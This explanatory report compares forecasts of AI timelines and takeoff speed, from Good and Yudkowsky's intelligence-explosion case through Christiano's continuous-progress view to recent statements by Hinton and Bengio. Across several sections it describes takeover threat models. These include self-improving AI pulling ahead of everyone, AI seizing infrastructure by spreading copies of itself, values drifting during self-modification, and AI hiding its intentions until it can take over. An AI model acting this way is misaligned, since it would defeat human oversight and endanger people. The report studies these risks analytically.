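# How fast AI researchers outside the rationalist movement expect AI to advance, and whether their concern depends on it

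## Timelines, takeoff speed and sudden jumps are three different questions

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day surpass the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, a level researchers call superintelligence. Some people who study this prospect fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests in ways that nobody can stop or reverse. The time available to prevent this depends on how fast AI advances, and people who share the fear disagree about how fast that will be.

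The rationalist movement grew up around blogs of the late 2000s, chiefly those of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their readers wanted to reason better and came to see AI as a danger to humanity. The movement overlaps with effective altruism, which tries to work out where money and careers do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Early rationalist writers expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in a sudden burst.

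Several prominent academics came to worry about AI later than the rationalists and by other routes, and commentators often say they expect AI to advance more gradually. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI.

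The idea of a sudden burst is older than any of these groups. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

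Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the passage and notes that many people have since questioned what Good found unquestionable. The loop Good described is now called recursive self-improvement. Good gave no figure for how long the explosion would last, but he did predict that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). That forecast was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because it concerns what happens once such a machine exists, whenever that is.

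The argument has attracted new interest because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of this. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see a better tool for people to use, closer to the step from machine code to modern programming languages.

### When, how long and by what path

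A timeline is the time left until AI reaches a stated level, such as human level. Small changes in how that level is worded change the answer a lot. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is partly due to the difference between what machines can do and what employers hand over to them.

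Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens, regardless of when it begins. Sarma and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND also treat the speed of capability gain as a separate dispute from the date of arrival.

Neither number measures whether progress comes in sudden jumps. A discontinuity in level is a sudden jump in ability far above the earlier trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. In 2007, the ratings of chess programs jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than ten years' worth seem to be rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts had verified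 only about five. Nuclear weapons show why such jumps happen. A chain reaction does not start until every necessary piece is in place, so engineers had no weak but working bomb to improve.

A discontinuity in rate is a sharp rise in the pace of progress, without any single leap in ability. It is easy to confuse with fast growth, which need not contain a break. Firearms improved far more quickly during the industrial revolution than before it, but *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, classes their history as continuous because many small inventions added up to a steepening curve. Good's loop might run the same way. AI Impacts points out that each round of self-improvement might be only a little faster than the one before. That would not strictly be a discontinuity, though people living through it might find it hard to tell the difference.

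Timelines, takeoff speeds and sudden jumps can combine freely. Suppose, for example, that testers score AI on general ability, with 100 points for human level and 1,000 for superintelligence, and that the best system today scores 70.

Ana expects AI to gain 10 points a year and reach human level in 3 years. She then expects AI to take over much of the research and the pace to rise at once to 90 points a year, so the remaining 900 points take 10 years. Her forecast has a short timeline, a long takeoff and a discontinuity in rate, but the score never moves by more than about a quarter of a point in a day.

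Ben expects AI to gain only three-quarters of a point a year, which puts human-level AI 40 years away. He then expects it to gain all 900 remaining points within one week. If they come in a single step, when somebody switches on a new design, Ben predicts a discontinuity in level worth 1,200 years of progress at the old pace. If they come at about five points an hour, he predicts an enormous discontinuity in rate.

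Carla thinks the score has been doubling every year and will keep doing so. She expects AI to reach human level in about six months and superintelligence about three years and four months later, with no break in the trend.

Ana expects superintelligence in 13 years and Ben in 40, but Ben expects far less time between the first human-level system and the end of the takeoff. A fourth person could consistently combine Ana's 3 years to human-level AI with Ben's one-week takeoff, or Ben's 40 years with Ana's decade-long takeoff.

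A forecast date for superintelligence combines the time until human-level AI with the length of the takeoff that follows. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that Hinton and Bengio both expect superintelligence in as little as five years. If it did arrive then, the takeoff could not have lasted longer than five years unless human-level AI already exists. But the forecast is consistent with four years to human-level AI and one year of takeoff, or with one year and then four, and either path could include a sudden jump.

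### How slow is "slow"?

The scale that many later writers borrow comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, summarises it:

| Bostrom's term | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | decades or centuries |
| Moderate takeoff | months or years |
| Fast takeoff | minutes to days |

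Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and did not rule out a slow one. The speed matters because it limits how people could respond. Over decades, a legislature could pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one, but within days people could rely only on what they had already prepared. Yudkowsky, who has argued that takeoff would be fast, uses the term "hard takeoff", which in this report means a takeoff that lasts minutes to days, or at most weeks, and usually happens inside one project.

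The middle of the scale is very wide. Takeoffs of two months and nine years both count as "moderate", though a parliament might not have time to hold hearings during the first. We therefore learn little from hearing that a scientist expects moderate growth. The scale also doesn't specify the shape of the path. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, Bostrom's own illustrative curve has no jump but bends sharply upward twice, first when AI reaches human level and again at the "crossover", the point after which AI does most of the work of improving itself.

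In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a different test, based on economic output instead of intelligence. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes his definition.

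Even a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition would be much faster than present growth. World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. In a slow takeoff, output could rise from 100 to 200 in four years and then to 400 a year later. At 3 per cent a year, it would reach only about 116 over the same five years.

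Anything faster would have almost no precedent, and by this standard the industrial revolution counts as slow. AI Impacts reviewed estimates of past world output and found one clear case of a doubling that no earlier doubling had foreshadowed in this way, between 4000 and 3000 BC. It found another probable case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, but the figures for that period are sparse.

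So Christiano and Bostrom mean very different things by "slow". Christiano expected the step from very powerful AI to incredibly powerful AI to take years, rather than months or decades, and Bostrom would call that pace moderate. They were also measuring different periods. Bostrom measured from human-level AI onward, while Christiano was mainly concerned with the approach to it. Christiano thought AI safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would be very quick once human-level AI existed, but disagreed about whether weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then.

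The economic test has its own weakness, which Yudkowsky pressed in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. Regulation and reluctance to adopt new tools can keep AI's effects out of the output figures for years. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until a superintelligent system ended the world economy. If he is right, a test that waits for output to double in four years would give no warning.

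Others accept Christiano's picture but object to the word "slow". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean a long timeline. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

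Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, but their answers may be linked. If weaker AI already speeds up research, progress accelerates before AI reaches human level, and human-level AI arrives sooner than it would if all the acceleration came afterwards. For a problem of given difficulty, a smoother takeoff therefore goes with a shorter timeline. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues, conversely, that a slow, continuous takeoff is likelier if timelines are short than if they are long. A scientist who comes to expect human-level AI twenty years sooner has therefore not necessarily moved towards the early rationalists' view of takeoff, and may have moved away from it.

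### Who counts as independent

In this report, independent researchers are scientists who built their careers and reputations outside effective-altruist and rationalist networks, such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell. All three were well known in the field before either movement had much of a public presence, and none of them owed that reputation to a view about AI risk.

The label is still contestable, because it describes where a researcher's career began and not whom they worked with later. Hinton and Bengio both co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with people from universities, from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and from GovAI and Forethought, two research groups with roots in effective altruism. Davidson, of the three-year model, was another co-author. A sceptic could fairly ask how separate the camps still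 are.

However, co-authorship in 2026 cannot explain a worry that Hinton and Bengio had already voiced publicly in 2023, and people often work together because they already agree. Earlier influence is harder to rule out. By 2023, Good's paragraph had been in print for decades and Bostrom's book for nine years, so a scientist with no tie to either movement could still have picked up the idea from the same texts. Showing that these scientists reached their views independently would require evidence of how each person's view formed and what premises it rests on.

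Speed is a good place to look for those premises. These scientists' concern may depend on a short timeline, on a sudden jump, or on neither, and the dependence may be only partial. Hastings-Woodhouse holds that smarter-than-human AI could threaten human existence with or without rapid self-improvement, but that an intelligence explosion would make the threat more likely. Someone with that view would still worry, though less, if they learned that takeoff would last thirty years.

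The answer bears on a common argument for taking AI risk seriously, which is that separate groups reached the same view of it through different reasoning. Effective altruists have already debated a version of this argument. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, observed that newer arguments for AI risk, in which many systems gradually gain power, shared little with the older story of a single system undergoing an intelligence explosion except the conclusion. If the academics and the early rationalists share only a conclusion, that conclusion may be stronger because it rests on more than one set of premises, or the two groups may fear different things and call them by the same name.

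## The older theoretical case for a rapid intelligence explosion

If each improvement made the next one much harder to find, the gains from Good's loop would shrink and a self-improving machine would stall. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much new ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself, which Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

Yudkowsky developed the case for high returns in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their nickname for a fast, local rise in one AI's ability. By "fast" Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours "rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). He set out the argument at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*,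 a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded.

### When reinvestment explodes

Yudkowsky's opening illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and how soon it is reinvested.

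Yudkowsky then describes what different values of k would mean for AI. If k is below 1, AI fizzles because each gain takes far more work than the last, and millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician accomplish only a little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI joins the world economy and growth gradually speeds up. If k is well above 1 and the delay is short, a single system improves itself explosively. A system that had to wait for new chip factories could grow only as fast as people built them, so Yudkowsky supposes that the system rewrites its own software, or rents or steals existing computers.

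He expects the explosion because an AI that could redesign itself would get better at finding improvements with every gain in ability. Until now, he argues, the processes that produce improvements have themselves hardly changed. Natural selection produced ever more complicated animals, but with rare exceptions, such as the invention of sex, those animals did not make natural selection work any better. People have built science and industry with much the same brains as the first farmers had.

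In the debate he compared this to a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so that a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the wheelbarrow's speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, the graph would be an exponential curve, even though the ground was no easier. Similarly, if constant effort produces steady progress on a problem, effort that grew with each success would produce explosive progress.

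Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system would stall without outside help if it was too weak to make useful changes to itself, and would improve rapidly if it was strong enough. He thought few systems would fall in between and improve slowly and steadily.

### What the evolution of the brain can show

All this assumes that intelligence does not become steeply harder to improve as it advances. Yudkowsky drew evidence for this from the hominids, the line of apes that led to modern humans. If improvements became steeply harder, each should have taken evolution far longer than the one before. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not require a vastly larger brain either, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

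The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little further benefit, a mutation that let the brain do the same work with less energy would have led to smaller brains, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy. Economists see the same pattern in lighting, which people spend more on when it becomes cheaper.

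This is reasonable evidence that returns did not collapse on the way up to human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens above it. To argue that progress can continue past that level, Yudkowsky points to flaws in human minds. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and neurons are far slower than transistors. He infers that there is plenty of room for improvement. Hanson replied that people can see a flaw without knowing how to fix it. He wrote that a person can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

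The gap between humans and chimpanzees may also make a better brain seem more useful than it is. People have language and writing, so knowledge builds up over centuries and across millions of minds. If this ability is a threshold, humans have already crossed it, and AI cannot gain from crossing it again. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself. One answer he considers is that people may only just have crossed the threshold, since AIs that could copy skills directly to one another would accumulate knowledge far better than people who have to talk. He does not claim to have settled the matter, and he concedes that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions.

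### One project or the whole world

High returns alone would make AI improve quickly everywhere. For one AI to overpower everybody else, its gains must also not spread to others. Yudkowsky points out that China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could easily import knowledge that other countries had already produced. He contrasts this with chimpanzees, which could not import human genes, so humans drew further and further ahead of them.

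He expected AI projects to behave more like separate species than like trading nations, because their designs would differ so much that an improvement to one would be hard to transfer to another, and because the leading teams would keep secrets. But he relied mostly on the returns being very large. If the leader's ability rose enormously in seven days, it could shut down a rival that was only seven days behind.

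Hanson doubted this "local" explosion above all. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his later description of it, in which a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI software and applies it to its own system. In 2008 he argued against the idea using the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools to help it build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever have improved its own tools until it was far ahead of the rest of the world, this one had an excellent chance. But Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from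 a large community of builders and users.

Hanson returned to the point in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. "Intelligence", he argued, is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and each task draws on many specialised skills. To innovate faster than the rest of the world put together, a project would need better versions of thousands of these skills. Better software might well help it write better software, but would help its competitors nearly as much. If the project hid its improvements, it would lose the income from selling them. Hanson compared the idea of one project outpacing the world to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and picturing a blacksmith who forges it alone and waves it about in the town square.

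Hanson also expected rapid change. Yudkowsky cites a forecast of his in which the world economy comes to double every month to a year. The two men disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had noticed that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared advances, and he no longer thought Hanson's picture completely unthinkable. He had also said in 2008 that it would count against his own picture if programmers could push an AI up to human level, then to the level of a very clever human and then a little beyond, with its ability still rising smoothly and no explosion. Collier notes in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that it has spent plenty of time there. That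 counts against the early picture of how AI would approach human level, but it doesn't rule out an explosion later, once AI can do the research without people.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom reduced the question of speed to a single line:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Takeoff is fast if optimization power rises sharply while recalcitrance stays low, and Bostrom expected optimization power to rise sharply once the system did most of the work of improving itself.

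An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a takeoff of days. On the same scale as before, human level scores 100 and superintelligence 1,000. People supply 10 units of effort a year, and each point takes one unit, so the score rises by 10 points a year. At 100, the system takes over its own development. Because it thinks quickly and runs in many copies, it supplies 100 units of effort a year for every point of its score. At human level that is 10,000 units a year, a thousand times what people supplied. If each point still takes one unit, the score at first rises at 10,000 points a year, then accelerates, passing 1,000 after about eight days.

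The result changes a great deal if the cost of a point changes along the way:

| How the cost of a point changes as the score rises | Cost at a score of 1,000 | Time from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to the score | 0.1 units | about 3 days |
| Stays the same | 1 unit | about 8 days |
| Rises with the square of the score | 100 units | about 6 months |
| Rises with the cube of the score | 1,000 units | about 3 years and 4 months |

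All four takeoffs begin with the same thousandfold increase in effort, but two would count as fast on Bostrom's scale and two as moderate. The formula helps organise the question, but the answer depends on what one assumes about recalcitrance. The philosopher David Thorstad has since challenged the growth assumptions behind this kind of argument.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the long-term future, wrote down very similar equations before he had read Bostrom's chapter. In his version, which appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), ability grows linearly while people do the work and exponentially once AI does. But Tomasik thought a gradual takeoff was more likely. He pointed out that slow exponential growth can stay behind fast linear growth for a long time, and that the problems might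 get harder as the systems got better.

### What the explosion added to the argument for catastrophe

A fast takeoff would not be a disaster in itself. Yudkowsky wrote that it could turn out well or badly depending on the AI's goals, and he argued separately that goals compatible with human survival would be very hard to build in. The explosion explained why people would be unable to put a mistake right. It did so in several steps, each of which needs something different to be true:

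1. There is no warning. AI remains too weak to do serious harm until shortly before it is too strong to stop, so no smaller disaster alerts anybody. This needs a sudden jump or a very steep rise.
2. There is no time to respond. Even people who see the danger cannot agree on a plan and carry it out. This needs a short takeoff.
3. Nobody can learn from failures. Engineers usually make things safe by watching early versions go wrong. Here the AIs that they can safely study differ so much from the dangerous one that the first real test is also the last. This needs a wide gap between one system and the next.
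4. The AI's goals change on the way up. An AI that alters itself haphazardly may also alter its values before it learns how to keep them fixed. This needs an AI that rewrites itself, at whatever speed.
5. One system can act alone. Its rivals, human or artificial, are too weak to restrain it. This needs one project to pull far ahead, which Hanson denied.

Yudkowsky was less committed to extreme speed than the word "foom" suggests. He wrote in 2008 that a takeoff of two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was talking about a single project, and that projects had previously kept secrets for two years. The slower the takeoff, the more the argument depends on outsiders not noticing it.

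The fifth step may not be essential either. Yudkowsky also considered a world in which many AIs trade improvements and grow together, much as Hanson expected. Human brains could not install those improvements, so people would tend to fall behind anyway, like a poor country closed to foreign investment.

### Disagreement among those who shared the worry

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists questions Hanson would like people worried about AI to answer, including what percentage of those who agree with them that the risk is big do so for the same reasons. Even among writers close to Yudkowsky, many had different reasons.

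Paul Christiano made the best-known case for continuous progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anybody builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will put it to work. The worked example above leaves this out, because it assumes that the system contributes nothing until it scores 100 and then does a thousand times as much as its makers. If a system that scored 90 could already supply 900 units of effort a year, progress would be about ninety times faster before AI reached human level. The takeoff might still be very quick, but it would follow a period in which progress had already sped up.

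Christiano also read the evidence from chimpanzees differently. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, so a large, easy improvement could go unused until conditions changed. AI companies are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they are unlikely to leave such an improvement unused for long. This is a good answer to the claim that AI must repeat the sudden rise of humans, but it is weaker if nobody yet knows how to look for the crucial improvement.

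When he and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky answered that smooth trends can mislead, because a measure of a system's errors may fall steadily for years without anyone being able to predict from the curve which new abilities will appear when. They struggled to find near-term events on which their theories disagreed, but they gave different odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky said at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. This favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because the odds differed by a factor of about two. It shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but not that it came in a jump.

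Tomasik leaned towards Yudkowsky's view for years but changed his mind in early 2014, after a friend argued that a shortage of computing power would slow AI down and let advances spread through society. He came to expect a "soft" takeoff, in which many parts of society change together as AI improves in small steps, though he did not rule out a hard one.

Tomasik also argued that improving machines much less intelligent than oneself, as people do now, ought to be easier than improving something equally intelligent. If self-improvement were so powerful, an intelligence explosion should therefore already be under way. This overlooks how many copies of an AI could work at once and how fast they could think. Tomasik accepted that speed and copying were perhaps the best arguments against his view.

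He also answered several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom had suggested that an AI might suddenly become able to read well and then absorb the whole internet. Tomasik replied that an AI that read like a ten-year-old would come after one that read like a six-year-old, and that developers would already have set the earlier one to work on the internet. Bostrom had also suggested that one focused project might outpace a world whose efforts were scattered. Tomasik pointed to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, which took about 15 people roughly four years to build, even with all the tools the rest of the world had made. A leap to world-beating intelligence would presumably take far more.

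Tomasik, a writer within this circle, was still worried about AI takeover in 2014. He thought even a human-level AI might seize control of vital infrastructure if it could spread copies of itself over the internet, with no "foom" required. He did not expect AI soon either, and put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75 per cent, provided that no major disaster intervened.

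### Whether the 2025 book still needs an explosion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for governments to stop the race to build one. The intelligence explosion has become much less prominent. According to Collier, the book discusses fast takeoff in two sentences of the introduction and doesn't really defend it, although it plays a major role in the three-chapter fictional story of an AI takeover.

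Collier thinks the argument depends on a fast takeoff anyway. The third step on the list above is the book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Collier replies that this holds only if today's AIs differ so much from a superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing useful, and that people will get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is quick. In response to an earlier version of the essay, Yudkowsky said he does not think his arguments depend on fast takeoff.

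William MacAskill objected on similar grounds. He thinks the book skips the crucial period, in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. During that period, people could align an AI slightly more capable than today's, meaning they would give it goals that match what they intend. They could then use that AI to help align the next one, and so on. For MacAskill, the question of whether unaided humans could align a vastly superior mind would be the right one only if AI skipped the stages in between.

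Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, defends their position in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He grants that nobody can be certain progress will be fast or uneven, and writes that the book leaves the matter out because it "isn't particularly relevant for its thesis". According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible but far from certain that AI will speed up AI research, and such a speedup wouldn't change the core problem. He thinks more time would help little, just as alchemists would have gained little from having ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. He still doubts that progress will be steady all the way to superintelligence, because trends in technology often hold for a few years and then give way to new ones, and a pattern that looks smooth only in hindsight doesn't help people plan.

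Bensinger also said the book's claim is that present safety work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill replied by asking how anybody could be so confident of that, especially if later researchers had near-human AIs to help them and had secured extra time.

MacAskill also expects a massive acceleration, and calls it the key challenge. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at the current rate will happen in one year. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to much larger explosions, and puts the risk from AI takeover between 1 and 10 per cent. His disagreement with the book is therefore less about whether AI progress will speed up than about whether people could use the intermediate systems to stay in control.

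Yudkowsky and Soares have also changed their reasons for some of the steps. In the older story, an AI's values went wrong as it rewrote itself. In the book, they stress that companies train AIs without being able to specify their values directly, so the values can be strange from the start. Collier complains that the conclusion has stayed the same while the underlying technology has changed completely. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the new premise is false. The new premise also does not require an intelligence explosion.

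The third step has changed in a similar way. MacAskill reports Yudkowsky as arguing that even gradual progress leads to a first occasion on which failure is fatal. However slowly an AI gains strength, it cannot fully show what it would do once it was able to take over while it is still too weak to do so. Gradual progress would still give researchers many systems just below the danger point to study, though how much they would learn is uncertain. The book's near-certainty of extinction depends on their learning very little. Without a sudden jump, Yudkowsky and Soares have to defend that assumption on other grounds, chiefly that alignment is too hard for the field to solve at any likely pace. Someone who thinks only that the danger is serious doesn't need to assume this.

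## What Hinton and Bengio have said about speed since 2023

Hinton and Bengio built their careers on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. Until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, neither thought such programs would soon rival people's general abilities. Both changed their minds in the following months and have warned about AI ever since. They have often said when they expect AI to overtake people, but have said much less about how quickly it would then pull ahead. What they have said on that question doesn't fit their reputation for expecting gradual growth.

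### Hinton's dates

Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. In May 2023, when he announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, though he said he had little confidence in it. In April 2025 he changed it to 4 to 19 years.

| When Hinton spoke | Time until AI is smarter than people | Calendar years |
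|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 30 to 50 years, or longer | about 2050 to 2070, or later |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | 4 to 19 years | 2029 to 2044 |

Hinton took one year off his estimate between 2023 and 2025, but almost two years had passed, so the dates he was forecasting moved slightly later. He made one big revision, in early 2023, and roughly kept to it for the next two years. None of these figures concerns how long a takeoff would last.

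In late May 2026, at a conference in New York, Hinton predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within ten years. He also expected it to match Albert Einstein, probably not in the next few years but within about twenty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, adds that Hinton sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. The ten years between his two forecasts do not establish that he is a gradualist, because both are outer limits and the real gap might be much shorter. A machine that beats mathematicians at mathematics also need not have reached human level in everything else.

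By November he sounded more urgent. He told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, according to Field (2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Field gives no number of years, so this is hard to compare with his earlier estimates.

The "three-year alarm bell" in the headline of Field's article came from Paul Christiano, who was also on stage. Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risks even in the next six to twelve months. Hinton did not endorse that timeline. Christiano had made the best-known case for continuous progress in 2018, and he now gives one of the shortest timelines in the field.

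### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton had long assumed that artificial neural networks were poor imitations of the brain. In early 2023 he came to suspect that they had one important advantage over brains, because digital systems can copy and share what they learn.

Everything a neural network has learned is stored in its connection strengths, or weights, which are numbers in a file. Anybody with the file can run a thousand identical copies. Each copy can read a different part of the internet and work out how its weights should change in response. The computers can then average those changes and apply the result to every copy, so that each one learns something from everything the others read. AI companies already train large models in much this way.

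People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, because no two brains have matching connections. A physicist has to put what she knows into sentences, and her students have to rebuild the knowledge in their own heads. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Bengio credits Hinton with this argument and says that human language carries a few bits per second, while computers can exchange trillions of weights. If a network had a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, a person reciting them at 10 bits per second would need about 50,000 years. A fast connection between two computers, at 100 billion bits per second, could send them in under three minutes.

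The following month, Bengio presented more of Hinton's arguments to a US Senate subcommittee. He said a person who read every day would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read all the text ChatGPT had been trained on. He added that AI systems can last more or less for ever because people can move their programs to new machines, while brains age and die (Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

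This argument is about how good AI can become, and it explains why Hinton doesn't expect progress to stop at human level. It does not depend on Good's loop of self-improvement, because the copies only pool what they have learned and nobody redesigns them.

It is less clear what Hinton's comparison between brains and computers implies for takeoff, because it is compatible with both steady progress and a sudden jump. AI systems have always had the advantage of sharing what they learn, and in 2023 they were still well below human level. The benefit of sharing is therefore already part of the trend, and there is no obvious reason for progress to speed up when AI reaches human level. There would be a reason if researchers found a much better method of learning. A system that learned as much from each page as a person does, and that also read the whole internet, would be far ahead of everyone as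 soon as it finished training.

### Hinton on AI that improves itself

Before 2026 Hinton said little in public about self-improvement. In October 2023 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI systems might escape human control by writing computer code to modify themselves. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* also names him, with Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, among researchers who have warned that AI able to replicate and improve on its own could threaten humanity's existence within our lifetime. Neither warning includes a forecast of how fast such AI would improve.

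In May 2026 he went further and described how a system could keep improving without much human help. In mathematics, he said, AI can come up with its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. He compared this to AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by imitating expert players and became far stronger than any of them once it generated its own training games. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar with ordinary beliefs. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it has found a mistake, and correcting that mistake improves the model. Lichtenberg reports him concluding that language models "can get hugely smarter without a lot more data".

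If he is right, a shortage of text to train on won't slow AI down much. But a contradiction shows only that at least one of a model's beliefs is false, not which one, and a set of beliefs can be consistent and still wrong. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but testing a medical claim may require a trial, which can't be rushed.

Hinton first addressed the intelligence explosion at length in autumn 2026. He and Bengio signed the September 2026 paper on what could happen if AI takes over AI research. 董 describes it as Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In a post about the paper on X on 3 October, Hinton wrote that the idea of an explosion driven by self-improvement had been around for a long time, but that many researchers at the forefront of the field had only recently come to think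 it might happen soon.

According to this remark, researchers now expect an explosion to start sooner, but it doesn't cover how many weeks or years the explosion would last. It also describes a change in what other people believe, although Hinton probably wouldn't have signed the paper if he thought their view was unreasonable.

Three days later, in an interview with the podcaster Nayeema Raza, he gave a shorter deadline than any in his earlier forecasts. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a write-up on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports him as saying that people may have only a year or two left to write rules and build safety tests if AI keeps improving quickly and starts helping to develop the next generation of AI. He was not predicting when superintelligence would arrive. Hinton wants developers to prove that an advanced system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must with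 a new medicine. He doesn't think anybody can or should stop AI development altogether.

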